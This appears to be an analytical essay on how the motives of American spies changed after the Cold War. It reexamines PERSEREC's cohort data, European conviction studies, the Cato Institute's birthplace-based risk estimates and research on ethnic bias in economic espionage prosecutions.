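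A few connected cases can also change the totals. Three of the recent money cases come from Tai-Shen Kuo's operation: Kuo, Gregg Bergersen, and James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who later worked for US Pacific Command. Fondren wrote papers for Kuo's contact in China at $800 to $1,500 each, and Herbig thinks money was his main motive. The FBI arrested all three men in 2008 and 2009, after the third report's data cutoff, so this one operation probably accounts for a fifth of the net increase in money cases.

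The wider range of offenses complicates the comparison further. Four people in the recent cohort had only violated export controls. If all four were mainly after money, leaving them out would put divided loyalties ahead by 24 to 21. The motives of the 11 who had only acted as foreign agents are harder to guess. John Yai, a Korean-born businessman, sent publicly available information to North Korea, and his handlers paid him for it. Linda and Nilo Hernandez gave Cuba public information about exile communities in Florida as part of its intelligence work. The offense is much the same in both cases, but we can't infer from it why any of the three committed it.

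Herbig believes the wider range of offenses helped to increase divided loyalties. She may be right, but she does not publish motives by type of offense, so the wider range could have increased or reduced them. Which motive comes first depends on whether four exporters are counted.

The older cohorts changed in the opposite direction. Together they had a net gain of six people, all under divided loyalties. The number listed under money stayed at 30 in the first cohort and 47 in the second. The late additions include the Myerses and Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the FBI arrested 23 years after he stopped spying.

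Wood and Wiskoff found that ideological spies generally had longer careers, and that money was an especially common motive among people caught on their first attempt. Someone who tries to sell documents to a stranger has to risk approaching a buyer, whereas a believer with one trusted handler may have no reason to take that risk. If so, some of the spies motivated by loyalty who began after 1990 are still undiscovered, and the 2017 report's figure of 24 is too low relative to the 25.

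### How much depends on the 1980s

Money was the strong motive for 64% of people who began spying in the 1980s and 37% of those who began later. Chance is unlikely to explain all of this 26-point fall. Compared with the 1947–1979 cohort, the fall is only seven points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of about 10. The data therefore do not show that recent spies care less about money than those of the early Cold War did.

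The earlier cohort is the fairer comparison because the 1980s cohort included so many servicemen, who were especially likely to spy for money. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, among spies with a single motive, three-quarters of servicemen but only a quarter of civilians claimed to be spying for money. Since most of the recent spies are civilians, the share spying for money would probably have fallen from its 1980s level even if neither group's motives had changed.

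In the 2008 data, money was the strong motive for 27% of the third cohort, down from 67% of the second and 45% of the first. The people added by 2017 removed most of the difference between the third cohort and the first.

The rise in divided loyalties is better supported. They were the strong motive for 22% of the first cohort, 18% of the second and 36% of the third, an increase of 14 points from the first cohort or 18 from the second. The decline of money accounts for only part of this increase, and the disappearance of coercion accounts for about as much. Between the first and last cohorts, the shares for money and coercion each fell seven points. Coercion fell because foreign intelligence services had blackmailed or threatened five earlier people into spying, but no one after 1990.

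Starting the comparison earlier would weaken even this result. In their 1992 study, Wood and Wiskoff had motives for 115 people: 60 spied mainly for money, 21 for ideology, 17 out of disgruntlement or revenge, 10 to ingratiate themselves, four under coercion, and three for thrills or self-importance. Only 14 spies began between 1945 and 1949, but 12 of them were ideological. Most of that early group had links to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Only nine more ideological spies began in the following four decades.

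Wood and Wiskoff described a shift in motive from ideology in the 1940s to money in the 1980s. They reported that money was at least part of the motive for 17 of the 24 people who began spying in the 1970s and 42 of the 48 who began in the 1980s.

(Elsewhere they put the figure for the 1980s at 69%, although 42 of 48 is 88%. The lower figure is probably a share of motives, like Herbig's 28%. They count 19 ideological spies among 56 civilians, which is about a third, yet give ideology as 24% for civilians.)

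The later reports left the atomic spies, the largest cluster of ideological spies, out of the baseline. As a rough check, if all 14 early cases were put back into the 1947–1979 cohort, with the 12 ideological ones counted under divided loyalties, the cohort would have 27 people with divided loyalties out of 82. That is 33%, compared with 36% since 1990. This probably overstates the effect, since a few of the 14 may have begun after 1947 and already be in the cohort, but most of the rise would still disappear.

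Even a count that starts in 1945 leaves out the height of ideological spying. Herbig and Wiskoff describe Americans who began helping the Soviet Union in the 1930s, often because the Depression and the rise of fascism had made Communism look like the best hope. The wartime Soviet cables that American codebreakers later deciphered contain code names for some 350 cooperating Americans, far more than the PERSEREC database lists. Loyalty to a foreign cause was therefore not new in the 1990s, but had become less common among known spies during the Cold War and then more common again.

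### The 2002 report and the newspapers

The claim about loyalty predates the 57% figure. In 2002 Herbig and Wiskoff reported that money had become more dominant as a motive over time, but also that spies since the end of the Cold War were more likely to cite divided loyalties as their single motive, "with half of the cases citing divided loyalties". The two findings are compatible because the first covers the whole period and is strongly influenced by the many mercenary spies of the 1980s.

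It is unclear which group the half refers to. Herbig and Wiskoff counted about 20 people who had begun spying since 1991, half of whom would be ten. Six years later, Herbig found only eight people whose sole motive was divided loyalties, in a larger group that went back to 1990. Unless coders recoded several cases in between, the half must refer only to people with a single motive, which would mean fewer than ten. The idea that divided loyalty had become the main motive probably began with a handful of cases.

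Newspapers, including The New York Times and The Washington Times, reported the shift from money to divided loyalty when the 2008 report came out. They had good reason to, since loyalty led money by 17 people to 10 in the newest data available. But those accounts describe 37 people, and PERSEREC published a larger count nine years later. The fourth report no longer supports the claim that loyalty is the leading motive, so the newspaper accounts are not good evidence for it today.

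### Which version of the claim holds up

Combining the two Cold War cohorts gives a somewhat firmer estimate. Divided loyalties were the strong motive for 28 of the 142 people who began spying before 1990 (20%) and 24 of the 67 who began afterwards (36%). The 95% interval for the increase runs from about three to 29 percentage points, so some increase among known spies seems likely, although it could be trivial or very large. When motives of any rank are counted, divided loyalties also rose, from about a quarter of people in each Cold War cohort to 45%.

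These intervals are too narrow because they treat spies as if they were sampled independently, when many acted together. The Myerses were married, Kuo recruited both Bergersen and Fondren, and five naturalized citizens in the 2008 database belonged to one Cuban network, Red Avispa. The intervals also don't account for coders' mistakes or for spies who have not been caught, and more careful calculation would not reduce either problem.

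The claim that divided loyalties replaced money as the leading motive had some support in 2008 but has very little now. The 2017 data support a weaker claim, that divided loyalties rose from a distant second during the Cold War to roughly level with money among people who began spying between 1990 and 2015. Money was a less common motive than in the 1980s, but it was still a motive for more than half of the recent spies and only slightly less common than among those who began before 1980.

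## Why motives changed, and whether the change lasted

The collapse of the Soviet Union is the obvious explanation for any change in American espionage after 1990, because it removed the main customer. In 2008 Herbig found that the Soviets were the final recipient for 87% of the spies who began before 1980 and 75% of those who began in the 1980s. Only 15% of later spies sent information to Russia. Her 2017 figures count attempts to pass information instead of people, since some spies approached several countries, but the change is about as large:

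| Recipient | 1947–1979 (69 attempts) | 1980–1989 (80) | 1990–2015 (77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union or Russia, and Eastern Bloc | 57 (83%) | 53 (66%) | 10 (13%) |
| Asia | 4 (6%) | 10 (13%) | 22 (29%) |
| Middle East | 3 (4%) | 3 (4%) | 15 (19%) |
| Central or South America | 1 (1%) | 5 (6%) | 11 (14%) |
| Western Europe | 2 (3%) | 1 (1%) | 4 (5%) |
| Al Qaeda | 0 | 1 (1%) | 4 (5%) |
| Recipients within the United States | 0 | 0 | 7 (9%) |
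| Africa or unknown | 2 (3%) | 7 (9%) | 4 (5%) |

In 1980, an American with secrets to sell knew to approach the Soviet Union. Ronald Pelton, a bankrupt former employee of the National Security Agency, telephoned the Soviets that year and described the agency's operations to them from memory over several meetings. The Soviet Union's allies also bought secrets. Zoltan Szabo, a US Army veteran working for Hungarian intelligence, recruited Clyde Conrad, a retired sergeant at a military archive in West Germany. Conrad recruited at least five more soldiers and made over a million dollars.

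Later sellers had more trouble. In 1990 Albert Sombolay, an Army cannon crewman in Germany, gave the Jordanian embassy in Brussels deployment information and samples of chemical weapons protection equipment. He made a similar offer to the Iraqi embassy in Bonn but got no response. Douglas Groat had broken into foreign embassies to steal codes for the CIA. After the agency suspended him in 1993, he spent years demanding money from it, and in 1997 he told two foreign embassies what he knew. He pleaded guilty to extortion for threatening to reveal more unless he received $1 million.

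If selling became harder, some people who only wanted money would presumably have given up, while people who wanted to help a particular country would still have known whom to approach. This fits the fall in money as a strong motive after the 1980s, but not the earlier change, when money became a more common motive between the first two cohorts even though the Soviet bloc's share of attempts fell. China also remained a rich customer. It had paid Larry Wu-Tai Chin, a CIA translator, a salary that may have approached $1 million, and according to Herbig it was the recipient in 15 attempts after 1990, more than any other country. The loss of the Soviet buyer probably reduced mercenary spying, but it is unclear from the figures by how much.

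The end of the Cold War explains the decline of coercion better. Communist intelligence services had threatened relatives who could not leave Eastern Europe, and that threat lost its force once the borders opened. They had also blackmailed gay Americans, which became less effective as homosexuality gained legal and social acceptance. (Threats may not have ended altogether. Najib Shemami, a Detroit importer who reported to Iraqi intelligence before the 2003 invasion, claimed that the Iraqis had threatened him with torture.)

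### Unpaid spies

Herbig's 2008 report treated the disappearance of payment as a striking trend. The share of spies who received nothing rose from 34% to 59% and then to 81%, and she gave two reasons. In the 1980s the authorities intercepted more spies before anyone could pay them, and after 1990 more spies acted from divided loyalties and refused money. With the additional cases in the 2017 report, the last figure fell to 68%:

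| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received nothing | 19 of 54 (35%) | 41 of 68 (60%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Received $10,000 or more | 25 of 54 (46%) | 13 of 68 (19%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Intercepted before passing anything | 6 of 68 (9%) | 29 of 74 (39%) | 19 of 67 (28%) |
| Money as strong motive | 30 of 68 (44%) | 47 of 74 (64%) | 25 of 67 (37%) |

(The first two rows cover only the people whose payment is known.)

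The rise from 60% to 68% is small and could easily be due to chance. Most of the decline in payment happened earlier, between the first cohort and the second, when the Soviet Union was still buying secrets. Large payments also became much rarer in the 1980s, then slightly more common afterwards. Conrad, Chin, John Walker and Aldrich Ames had become millionaires, but nobody who began spying after 1990 did.

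Spies received money less often in the 1980s than before, even though more of them spied for money, because the authorities caught so many before they could make a sale. Payment depends on whether the spy succeeds and whether the buyer is generous, so it is a poor measure of the spy's motive.

Interceptions also help to explain why more people in the recent cohort received nothing. Compared with the first cohort, it had 15 more unpaid people and 13 more whom the authorities intercepted. Not everyone intercepted appears in the payment figures, but interceptions could account for most of the difference. Across all three cohorts, the authorities intercepted 46 of the people who went unpaid. Another 24 were believers who did not seek payment, and 24 more passed information but received nothing for reasons Herbig does not give.

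### Easier contact and a changed workforce

In 2017 Herbig suggested three reasons for the rise in divided loyalties. Better transport, communications and the internet make it easier to keep up ties with other countries. More of the people with access to sensitive information have such ties. And the 2017 report covers a wider range of offenses than its predecessors.

Some of her figures support the idea that contact became easier. The share of spies with business or professional connections abroad was 18% in the first cohort, 19% in the second and 58% in the third. The share with continuing cultural links, such as speaking the language of origin at home, went from 9% to 15% to 51%. But the share with relatives abroad was slightly lower in the last cohort (46%) than in the first (53%). This is roughly what one would expect if travel and the internet were responsible, since they help people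 do business abroad and follow another country's politics but don't give them more relatives there. The number of spies born in the United States who had business or professional connections abroad also rose, from six in each of the earlier cohorts to 19 in the last.

Some of the rise may only reflect fuller reporting, however, since the figures count a tie only where a published source mentions one.

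The internet made it easier to reach a foreign recipient, but it doesn't by itself explain why loyalty gained on money as a motive, because it also helped people who wanted money. Only one person in the database used the internet to begin spying before 1990, and six or eight have done so since (Herbig's table and text give different numbers). Hassan Abujihaad was one of them, but Timothy Smith also expected to find customers online for his stolen disks.

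Herbig connects the change to a broader culture in which people feel less bound to a single country. She quotes the wife of Dongfan Chung, an engineer convicted of economic espionage for China: "I'm Chinese, I'm American. How beautiful is that!" But Chung is in the 1947–1979 cohort, and so is Ben-Ami Kadish, whose other loyalty was to Israel. People could evidently feel loyal to two countries well before the internet. The feeling may have become more common since, but the database cannot show this because it leaves out people who felt that way but did not spy.

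Her second reason, the changed workforce, is plausible but hard to test. She gives no figures for how many employees with access to secrets had foreign ties in each period. This explanation also applies only to people who held such jobs, and 43% of the recent cohort had no security clearance when they began. Changes in who received clearances cannot account for the members of Red Avispa, the Cuban network in Florida, who tried and failed to find work on military bases that would give them access to classified information.

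A more specific version of this explanation is that agencies needed linguists after the September 11 attacks in 2001, so they hired more people with close ties to other countries. That need may have created some opportunities for spies, but Herbig's 2008 report mentions only two translators among the recent offenders. Even if both acted from divided loyalties, they would be only two of the 17 people for whom that was a strong motive at the time. A thorough test would also have to include analysts and advisers hired for their knowledge of a region.

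Language skills were a way into American agencies long before 2001. Chin joined Chinese intelligence in the 1940s, came to the United States to collect information, and became a CIA translator and analyst. Karl Koecher trained with Czechoslovak intelligence for two years before he emigrated, and got a CIA translating contract in 1973.

Ali Mohamed, a former Egyptian officer, is the clearest example of an agency's need for expertise outweighing its caution. He enlisted in the US Army in 1986 and advised it on culture and military matters while working for the Islamist militant Ayman al-Zawahiri. In 1988 he used his leave to fight in Afghanistan. His superiors reported this, but neither the Army nor the intelligence agencies responded. Mohamed later used Army manuals classified Secret to write a textbook for Al Qaeda recruits. All three men had chosen their side before they got access to American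 secrets, so a foreign tie did not gradually draw them into spying.

### The foreign-agent law

The third reason is the wider range of offenses, and the most important addition is acting as a foreign agent. Congress first required foreign agents to register in 1938, when it was worried about hidden propaganda from Nazi Germany. In spy cases, prosecutors mostly use a related criminal law, section 951 of Title 18, which covers people who agree to operate in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control. A violation carries a maximum sentence of ten years and is easier to prove than espionage.

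According to Herbig, prosecutors charged twice as many people as foreign agents after 2001 as in any earlier decade. But some of those people had begun spying long before, so they belong to earlier cohorts. The FBI arrested Carlos Alvarez, a psychology professor in Florida, in 2006, although he had been reporting to Cuba since 1977. Herbig lists 12 foreign agents in the first cohort, five in the second and 13 in the third, which is 18%, 7% and 19% of each group. (Two of the 12 are there by inference, because one killed himself before trial and an Austrian court tried the other.)

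The recent cohort thus contains 13 foreign agents, only one more than the first. Two of the 13 had also committed classic espionage, compared with eight of the 12 in the first cohort. Earlier prosecutors apparently added the foreign-agent charge to espionage cases as a fallback if the main charge failed, while recent prosecutors have used it against people who never had access to secrets.

The other 11 people in the recent cohort mostly did a different kind of work from Ames or Pelton. Five belonged to Red Avispa, which watched military bases from outside and infiltrated groups opposed to Fidel Castro. Mohamad Soueid recruited people in the United States to film protests against Bashar al-Assad so that Syrian intelligence could identify the protesters. Shemami named Iraqis in America who might guide American troops or run for office in Iraq. Both men informed on immigrants whom a foreign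 ruler saw as a threat, and neither had classified material to give away.

Some of these spies probably did not have divided loyalties at all. Sami Latchin came to the United States in 1993 on Saddam Hussein's orders to blend in and report on Iraqi opposition groups. He became an American citizen only because those orders required it. Nine people in the recent cohort worked for foreign intelligence services in this way, compared with one in each earlier cohort. Herbig suggests that there may be more such agents than before, the authorities may be catching more of them, or prosecutors may be charging them more readily as foreign agents.

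PERSEREC does not publish motives by type of offense, so the effect of these 11 cases on the share of people with divided loyalties is uncertain. With them, 24 of the 67 people in the recent cohort (36%) had divided loyalties as their strong motive. Without them, the share would be between 23% (13 of 56), if all 11 had that motive, and 43% (24 of 56), if none did. The lower figure is close to the 20% for the whole Cold War.

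The case histories allow a rough guess, which is not PERSEREC's coding. Suppose loyalty came first for the five members of Red Avispa, Soueid and Latchin. Suppose also that something else came first for the other four:

- John Yai, whose North Korean handlers paid him.
- Shaaban Shaaban, who offered to sell Iraq the names of CIA agents.
- Shemami, who traded information for permission to go on importing food.
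- Nathaniel Nicholson, who was helping his imprisoned father.

Removing all 11 leaves 17 of 56 people, or 30%, with divided loyalties as their strong motive. The Cold War figure would also fall slightly, to about 18%, because Kadish and Alvarez were among the few foreign agents of that period without an espionage conviction. By this count, the foreign-agent cases account for roughly a quarter of the rise.

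But the 2017 report also added leakers and people who broke export laws, and including them probably had the opposite effect. Leakers gave their information to other Americans, usually journalists, so loyalty to a foreign country would rarely have been their main motive. Motives in some export cases are hard to classify. John Reece Roth, a physics professor at the University of Tennessee, ignored warnings and let graduate students from China and Iran work on an Air Force drone project. He also shared research with professional contacts in China, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison. Neither greed nor loyalty to China or Iran seems to explain what he did.

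If none of the seven leakers or the four export violators acted mainly from divided loyalties, removing them and the foreign agents leaves 45 people, of whom 17 (38%) did act mainly from that motive. That is almost the same as the 36% for the whole cohort. Including a wider range of offenses therefore seems to have changed the kind of divided loyalty in the database more than its share of cases, by adding people who worked for foreign governments without holding a position of trust in the American one.

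### Why other motives rose

None of these explanations deals directly with ingratiation and recognition, which grew more than divided loyalties did when motives of every rank are counted. They may have grown because more people were drawn in by someone they knew. Among recruited spies, the share whose recruiter was a friend or relative rose from 21% in the first cohort to 44% in the second. It was 41% in the third, however, while the number of people motivated by ingratiation nearly doubled again. Recruitment by friends and family may therefore explain the first increase in ingratiation, but not the second.

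Herbig also points to the bond between spies and their handlers. She quotes letters that Robert Hanssen wrote to the Russians in 2000, complaining of their silence and calling them "my dear friends". Skilled handlers encourage spies to depend on them because it keeps nervous spies working. But handlers did this throughout the Cold War, so it cannot easily explain why only six people in the first cohort appear to have wanted to please someone.

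Better evidence is a more likely reason. The FBI now records many of its suspects. At least ten people in the recent cohort passed information in hotel or motel rooms, where the FBI had become skilled at recording conversations, and nobody in either earlier cohort is known to have done so. A recording like the one of Gregg Bergersen in Tai-Shen Kuo's car captures flattery, gratitude and career hopes as well as the cash. For a spy of 1955, the coders might have had only a newspaper report of the sum he received. If so, earlier spies may have wanted to please people just as often without it appearing in the records. The same problem affects divided loyalties as a secondary motive, but less so as a strong motive, because even a short report usually gives a spy's main reason.

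### Since 2015

PERSEREC's four reports stop at 2015, so they cannot show whether loyalty and money have stayed level among Americans who began spying later. The mix of motives for 1990 to 2015 may also change if more spies from those years are discovered. The cutoff also affects the recorded length of careers. Herbig calls it heartening that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% in the first cohort to 26% in the second and 18% in the third, but someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015.

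Researchers also cannot simply add later arrests as a new period, because a person whom the FBI arrests in 2026 might have started spying in 2024 or in 1985. The first news of an arrest often mentions payments, but the spy's beliefs may not become public until a trial or sentencing hearing.

Convictions in Europe give some idea of what spies elsewhere have done more recently. In *Espionage by Europeans*, Jonsson (2024) analyzed court convictions for spying against European members of NATO or the EU from 2010 to 2021. Previous research consisted mostly of single-case studies, many of them from English-speaking countries. An earlier version of this work, by Jonsson and Jakob Gustafsson, covered 62 people, 42 of whom were convicted, according to the Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022). The Polish research institute PISM puts the number of proceedings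 at 59 and adds that most cases involved Russian intelligence and nearly two-thirds were in Poland and the Baltic states.

The Swedish agency has since published a larger study, *Spies Among Us*, by Lindskog and colleagues. It covers 70 people convicted between 2008 and 2024, so it probably includes many of the same cases. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that 47 of the 70 had links to Russia and that more than half received money. China was second with six cases, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*.

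Russia accounts for about two-thirds of these cases, as the Soviet bloc did for American attempts in the 1980s. According to an unofficial summary by Breached.company, 41 of the 70 spies (59%) were paid. That is much higher than the 32% among recent American spies for whom payment status is known, and close to the 65% in the first American cohort. The comparison somewhat supports the missing-buyer explanation, since payment is common where Moscow is still the main customer. But the European study includes only convicted spies, and PERSEREC's broader criteria may include more people who never got far enough to be paid.

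Tom Røseth, an intelligence researcher at the Norwegian Defence University College who commented on the study for Science Norway, thinks money and the thrill of involvement matter most and ideology less. He says Russia's political system attracts fewer believers. He also says recruiters do not always reveal that they work for Russian intelligence, and a recruit who doesn't know which country he is helping can hardly be acting out of loyalty to it.

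Coercion has nearly disappeared among known American spies, but it persists in Europe. Røseth says that people in Ukraine are often forced to cooperate with Russian intelligence, either through family ties to Russia or by handlers who first lure them into a task that seems unrelated to it and then use that task against them. This supports Herbig's explanation for the decline of coercion in the United States, since threats against relatives work where the intelligence service can reach those relatives.

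The European figures also include many people who had no secrets to betray. Photography was the most common method in the Swedish study, and its subjects ranged from parliament buildings to shipments of military equipment. *Russia's low-level agents*, a separate study of 145 people who did covert work for Russia in Europe between 2022 and 2025, describes such agents as cheap and plentiful. A man paid a small fee to photograph a train is not comparable to an official who sells classified files, so a dataset that includes both will probably make money look like a more important motive for trusted employees than it is.

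According to Breached.company, recruitment in the Baltic states often relies on divided loyalties among Russian speakers and nostalgia for the Soviet era, while money is a more common motive in Western Europe. If this is accurate, Russian intelligence has appealed to different motives in different places during the same years, depending on whom it could reach. The mix of motives among spies could therefore change because recruiters worked in different places or approached different people, even if people in general had become no more loyal to other countries and no less interested in money.

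## From the share of spies to the risk a person poses

By Herbig's 2017 count, 34% of the Americans known to have begun spying in 1990 or later (23 of 67) were naturalized citizens. To judge the risk a person poses, a security officer would instead need to know how likely a naturalized citizen is to spy, and how that compares with the likelihood for a citizen by birth.

The comparison depends on how many naturalized citizens there were in the population the spies came from. If *s* is the naturalized share of the spies and *p* is the naturalized share of that whole population, then

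relative risk = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

The relative risk is the rate of spying among naturalized citizens divided by the rate among native-born citizens. Each bracket is an odds, meaning the number of naturalized people for every native-born one. Among the spies the odds are 23 to 44, or about 0.52. The result then depends entirely on *p*:

| Naturalized share of the population (*p*) | Relative risk |
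|---|---|
| 5% | 9.9 |
| 10% | 4.7 |
| 20% | 2.1 |
| 34% | 1.0 |

Based on the same 23 people, naturalized citizens could therefore be ten times as likely to spy as other Americans, or no more likely.

The value of *p* among people with access to secrets does not appear to be public. It could be lower than the share among all citizens, because background checks turn away some people with close ties abroad, but it could be higher in jobs that require foreign languages or advanced engineering.

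The small number of spies adds uncertainty. With 23 of 67 spies, the 95% interval for *s* runs from about 24% to 46%. If *p* were 10%, the relative risk could be from about 3 to 8.

*s* and *p* must also describe the same population. Of the 67 recent spies, 29 held no security clearance when they began, so the naturalized share of clearance holders is the wrong *p* for them. The five members of the Cuban network Red Avispa and the Iraqi agent Sami Latchin were naturalized but held no position of trust. Leaving out these six lowers the relative risk at *p* = 10% from 4.7 to 3.5. A proper calculation would also drop the native-born spies who had no access, which would raise the figure again.

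### Yearly rates

*p* is easy to find for citizens in general. According to the Census Bureau, there were about 8 million naturalized citizens in 1990, 12.5 million in 2000 and 17.5 million in 2010. The average for 1990 to 2015 was roughly 14 million, compared with about 255 million native-born Americans, so *p* was about 5%.

Over those 26 years, an average of about 1 in 16 million naturalized citizens a year began spying and later ended up in PERSEREC's database, compared with about 1 in 150 million native-born citizens. The relative risk is about ten, but both rates are very small. Nationwide, fewer than one naturalized citizen a year started spying and was later found out.

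Part of the gap comes from counting children, who make up about a quarter of the native-born population but few of the naturalized. Among adults, the relative risk would be closer to seven.

The rate is higher among people with clearances. If about four million people held one at any time, which is close to recent government counts, the 38 recent spies with clearances amount to about 1 in 2.7 million holders per year. Even at five or ten times the risk, nearly every naturalized clearance holder would be innocent.

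### The Cato Institute's estimates by birthplace

PERSEREC leaves out foreign nationals and almost all theft of company secrets. Nowrasteh (2021) tried to include both in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, a risk analysis for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He counted 1,485 people who had spied, or committed a related crime, on American soil between 1990 and 2019. For each country of birth, he added up the resident population and the number of temporary visitors admitted in each year, then divided the total by the number of identified spies.

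His definition of espionage is very broad. More than half of the 1,485 people (815) had violated the Arms Export Control Act, which restricts the export of weapons and information about them. Of those, 281 had supplied people in Mexico, probably drug cartels or other criminals. Nowrasteh therefore gives rates with and without the arms cases:

| Country of birth | All identified spies | Yearly rate | Without arms-export cases | Yearly rate |
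|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All foreign countries | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Iran | 84 | 1 in 120,000 | 60 | 1 in 168,000 |
| Taiwan | 41 | 1 in 517,000 | 27 | 1 in 785,000 |
| Russia | 35 | 1 in 499,000 | 19 | 1 in 919,000 |
| India | 26 | 1 in 2.7 million | 14 | 1 in 5.1 million |
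| South Korea | 17 | 1 in 2.1 million | 9 | 1 in 4.0 million |

Foreign-born people were thus about six times as likely as native-born Americans to become identified spies, or about five times without the arms cases. For people born in China, the ratio is 32 with the arms cases and 42 without them. (Nowrasteh says that Chinese-born people were 16 times as likely to be spies as their share of the population would suggest. This compares them with everyone in the country, including the foreign-born, so it is smaller than the ratio to native-born Americans.)

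The ratio is 42, but the underlying rate is only 1 in 614,000 per year, or about 1 in 20,000 over a 30-year career. Nowrasteh concludes that the danger from foreign-born spies justifies excluding individuals who pose a threat, but is too small to justify a ban on travel and immigration from China.

The ratio is also smaller for the kind of spying that PERSEREC studies. Excluding the arms cases, Nowrasteh lists 139 native-born and 135 foreign-born people who spied against the government. Using the populations implied by his other rates, foreign-born people were about 3.7 times as likely as native-born people to be spies of this kind.

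These figures are weak evidence about ancestry itself. Only five of the 583 native-born spies (0.9%) were ethnically Chinese, while Nowrasteh estimates that native-born Americans of Chinese ethnicity make up about 1.1% of the population. Five is a small number, but it gives no sign that Chinese ancestry raises the risk among people born in the United States. China also used many people with no Chinese background. Of the 276 people who spied for China, 171 (62%) were born there and 65 were born in the United States. (The text puts the China-born share at two-thirds, apparently because it divides all 184 China-born spies, including those who spied for other countries, by 276.) Even 62% may be too high, since Nowrasteh assumed that foreign-born spies meant to help their home country unless he found evidence otherwise.

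### Problems with the Cato rates

The relative risk depends heavily on how visitors are counted. Nowrasteh's rate for the foreign-born implies a population of about 66 million a year, in which a tourist who stays for a week counts as much as someone who lives in the country all year. Census figures suggest that the average number of foreign-born residents was only about 34 million. With the arms cases excluded, counting only residents would raise the relative risk from about five to about nine. But some of the spies were visitors, so leaving visitors out would be wrong too. It would be better to weight people by how long they stayed.

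Nowrasteh preferred to count too many spies rather than too few. He included fugitives, people awaiting trial, and people convicted only of lesser crimes, such as false statements, that came up in an espionage investigation. He acknowledges that some of them were probably innocent. He also warns that prosecutors may overlook spies from friendly countries. According to the government, Israeli spying in the mid-1990s was probably significant, but it rarely led to prosecution.

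His sources may add another bias. For government cases he relied mainly on PERSEREC, so his analysis is not an independent check on its figures. For commercial cases his first source was a database kept by Jeremy Wu, a retired Census Bureau adviser. Kim (2018), in *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, points out that Wu tries to list every espionage case related to China as well as every case under the Economic Espionage Act. The database is useful for advocacy but a poor basis for comparing Chinese defendants with others, because it covers more kinds of cases when they relate to China. If Nowrasteh kept the additional cases, they would inflate his rate for people born in China.

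### Who gets caught

Even a perfect list of identified spies would not give the true rates of spying, because some spies are easier to catch than others. When two groups are compared, the observed relative risk is the true relative risk multiplied by the ratio of their spies' chances of being caught.

Suppose two groups of equal size each contain ten spies. Investigators examine half of the first group and a tenth of the second, and recognize every spy they examine. They will catch about five spies in the first group and one in the second. The first group will appear five times as dangerous, although the true risk is the same in both. If investigators then use those results to decide where to look next, they will concentrate on the first group even more.

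Kim makes this argument about Chinese-American defendants, borrowing it from David Harris's work on police who stop Black drivers to look for drugs. Prejudice is one possible cause, but inexperience could be another. Nowrasteh suggests that many people who spy for China are amateurs, who get caught more often than trained spies. Spies for a foreign service that trains its agents well could likewise be undercounted, because fewer of them get caught.

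Kim's study is the best-known attempt to look for such a bias in economic espionage cases. He searched PACER, the federal courts' electronic record system, for prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to mid-2015 and found 136 cases with 187 individual defendants. The search missed some cases, apparently because clerks had recorded the charges incorrectly, so he treated the result as a random sample. Court records rarely state a defendant's ethnicity, so he inferred it from names, checking uncertain ones against news reports, press releases and Facebook.

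He classed defendants as "possibly innocent" if a jury acquitted them, prosecutors dropped all charges, or they pleaded guilty only to making false statements. This applied to 21% of defendants with Chinese names and 22% of all those with Asian names, but only 11% of those with Western names. The share of defendants with Chinese names also rose from 17% before 2009 to 52% afterwards. (One sentence in his discussion says that Asian defendants were twice as likely to be proven guilty, which is the reverse of his results.)

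*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) updated these figures to cover 276 defendants in 190 cases up to 2020. Kim produced it with the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans. The share of defendants who may have been innocent was now 25% for those with Chinese names and 26% for those with any Asian name, and still 11% for those with Western names. It was about one in three for Asian Americans, meaning those whom the records did not identify as foreign nationals.

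The update also shows how relying on public reports can skew a database. The Justice Department issued press releases about 83% of the defendants with Chinese names but only 51% of those with Western names. In the court records, Western names outnumbered Chinese names by 137 to 104. Someone who relied on the press releases would have found about 70 Western names and 86 Chinese ones, and would have wrongly concluded that the Chinese-named group was larger.

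PERSEREC relies heavily on press reports, so a similar bias could affect its figure of 23 out of 67. The bias is probably smaller, though, because PERSEREC includes almost no economic espionage, and newspapers cover most arrests for selling military secrets whatever the defendant's name.

### How strong the evidence of bias is

"Possibly innocent" is a loose category, as Kim acknowledges. Prosecutors sometimes drop charges in return for testimony, or because a judge excludes important evidence. Only ten Chinese-named defendants in the 2018 study were in the category. Kim also used a one-sided statistical test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test.

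Fang and Li (2021), two economists who otherwise build on Kim's work, make a more basic criticism in *Red Scare?*. They note that he did not try to separate prejudice from statistical discrimination, though either could explain a higher charging rate. In statistical discrimination, prosecutors charge more people from a group because they think its members commit the crime more often.

To separate them, Fang and Li used an outcome test. If prosecutors demand less evidence before they charge Chinese suspects, a larger share of those cases should fail in court. They collected 253 cases with 419 defendants, including 35 companies, from 1996 to mid-2021. Among defendants whose cases had closed, 30 of the 99 with Chinese names (30%) had their charges dismissed or were acquitted by a jury, compared with 39 of the 215 others (18%).

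The result depends partly on how one counts fugitives. Fang and Li list 33, 24 of them with Chinese names, and leave them out of those percentages. Kim counted fugitives as guilty in his 2018 study. If Fang and Li had done the same, the rates would have been 24% and 17%, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Fang and Li reasonably argue that people may flee because they expect unfair treatment. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, stayed in China for five years after her indictment, and a jury acquitted her on every count when she stood trial.

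Outcome tests also have a known weakness, the infra-marginality problem. The test should compare the weakest cases prosecutors would bring against each group, but researchers usually see only the average across all cases. Suppose prosecutors charge anyone they think is at least 70% likely to be guilty. If they catch many Western-named suspects in the act but few Chinese-named ones, the average case against a Western-named suspect will be stronger, even though the threshold is the same for both groups.

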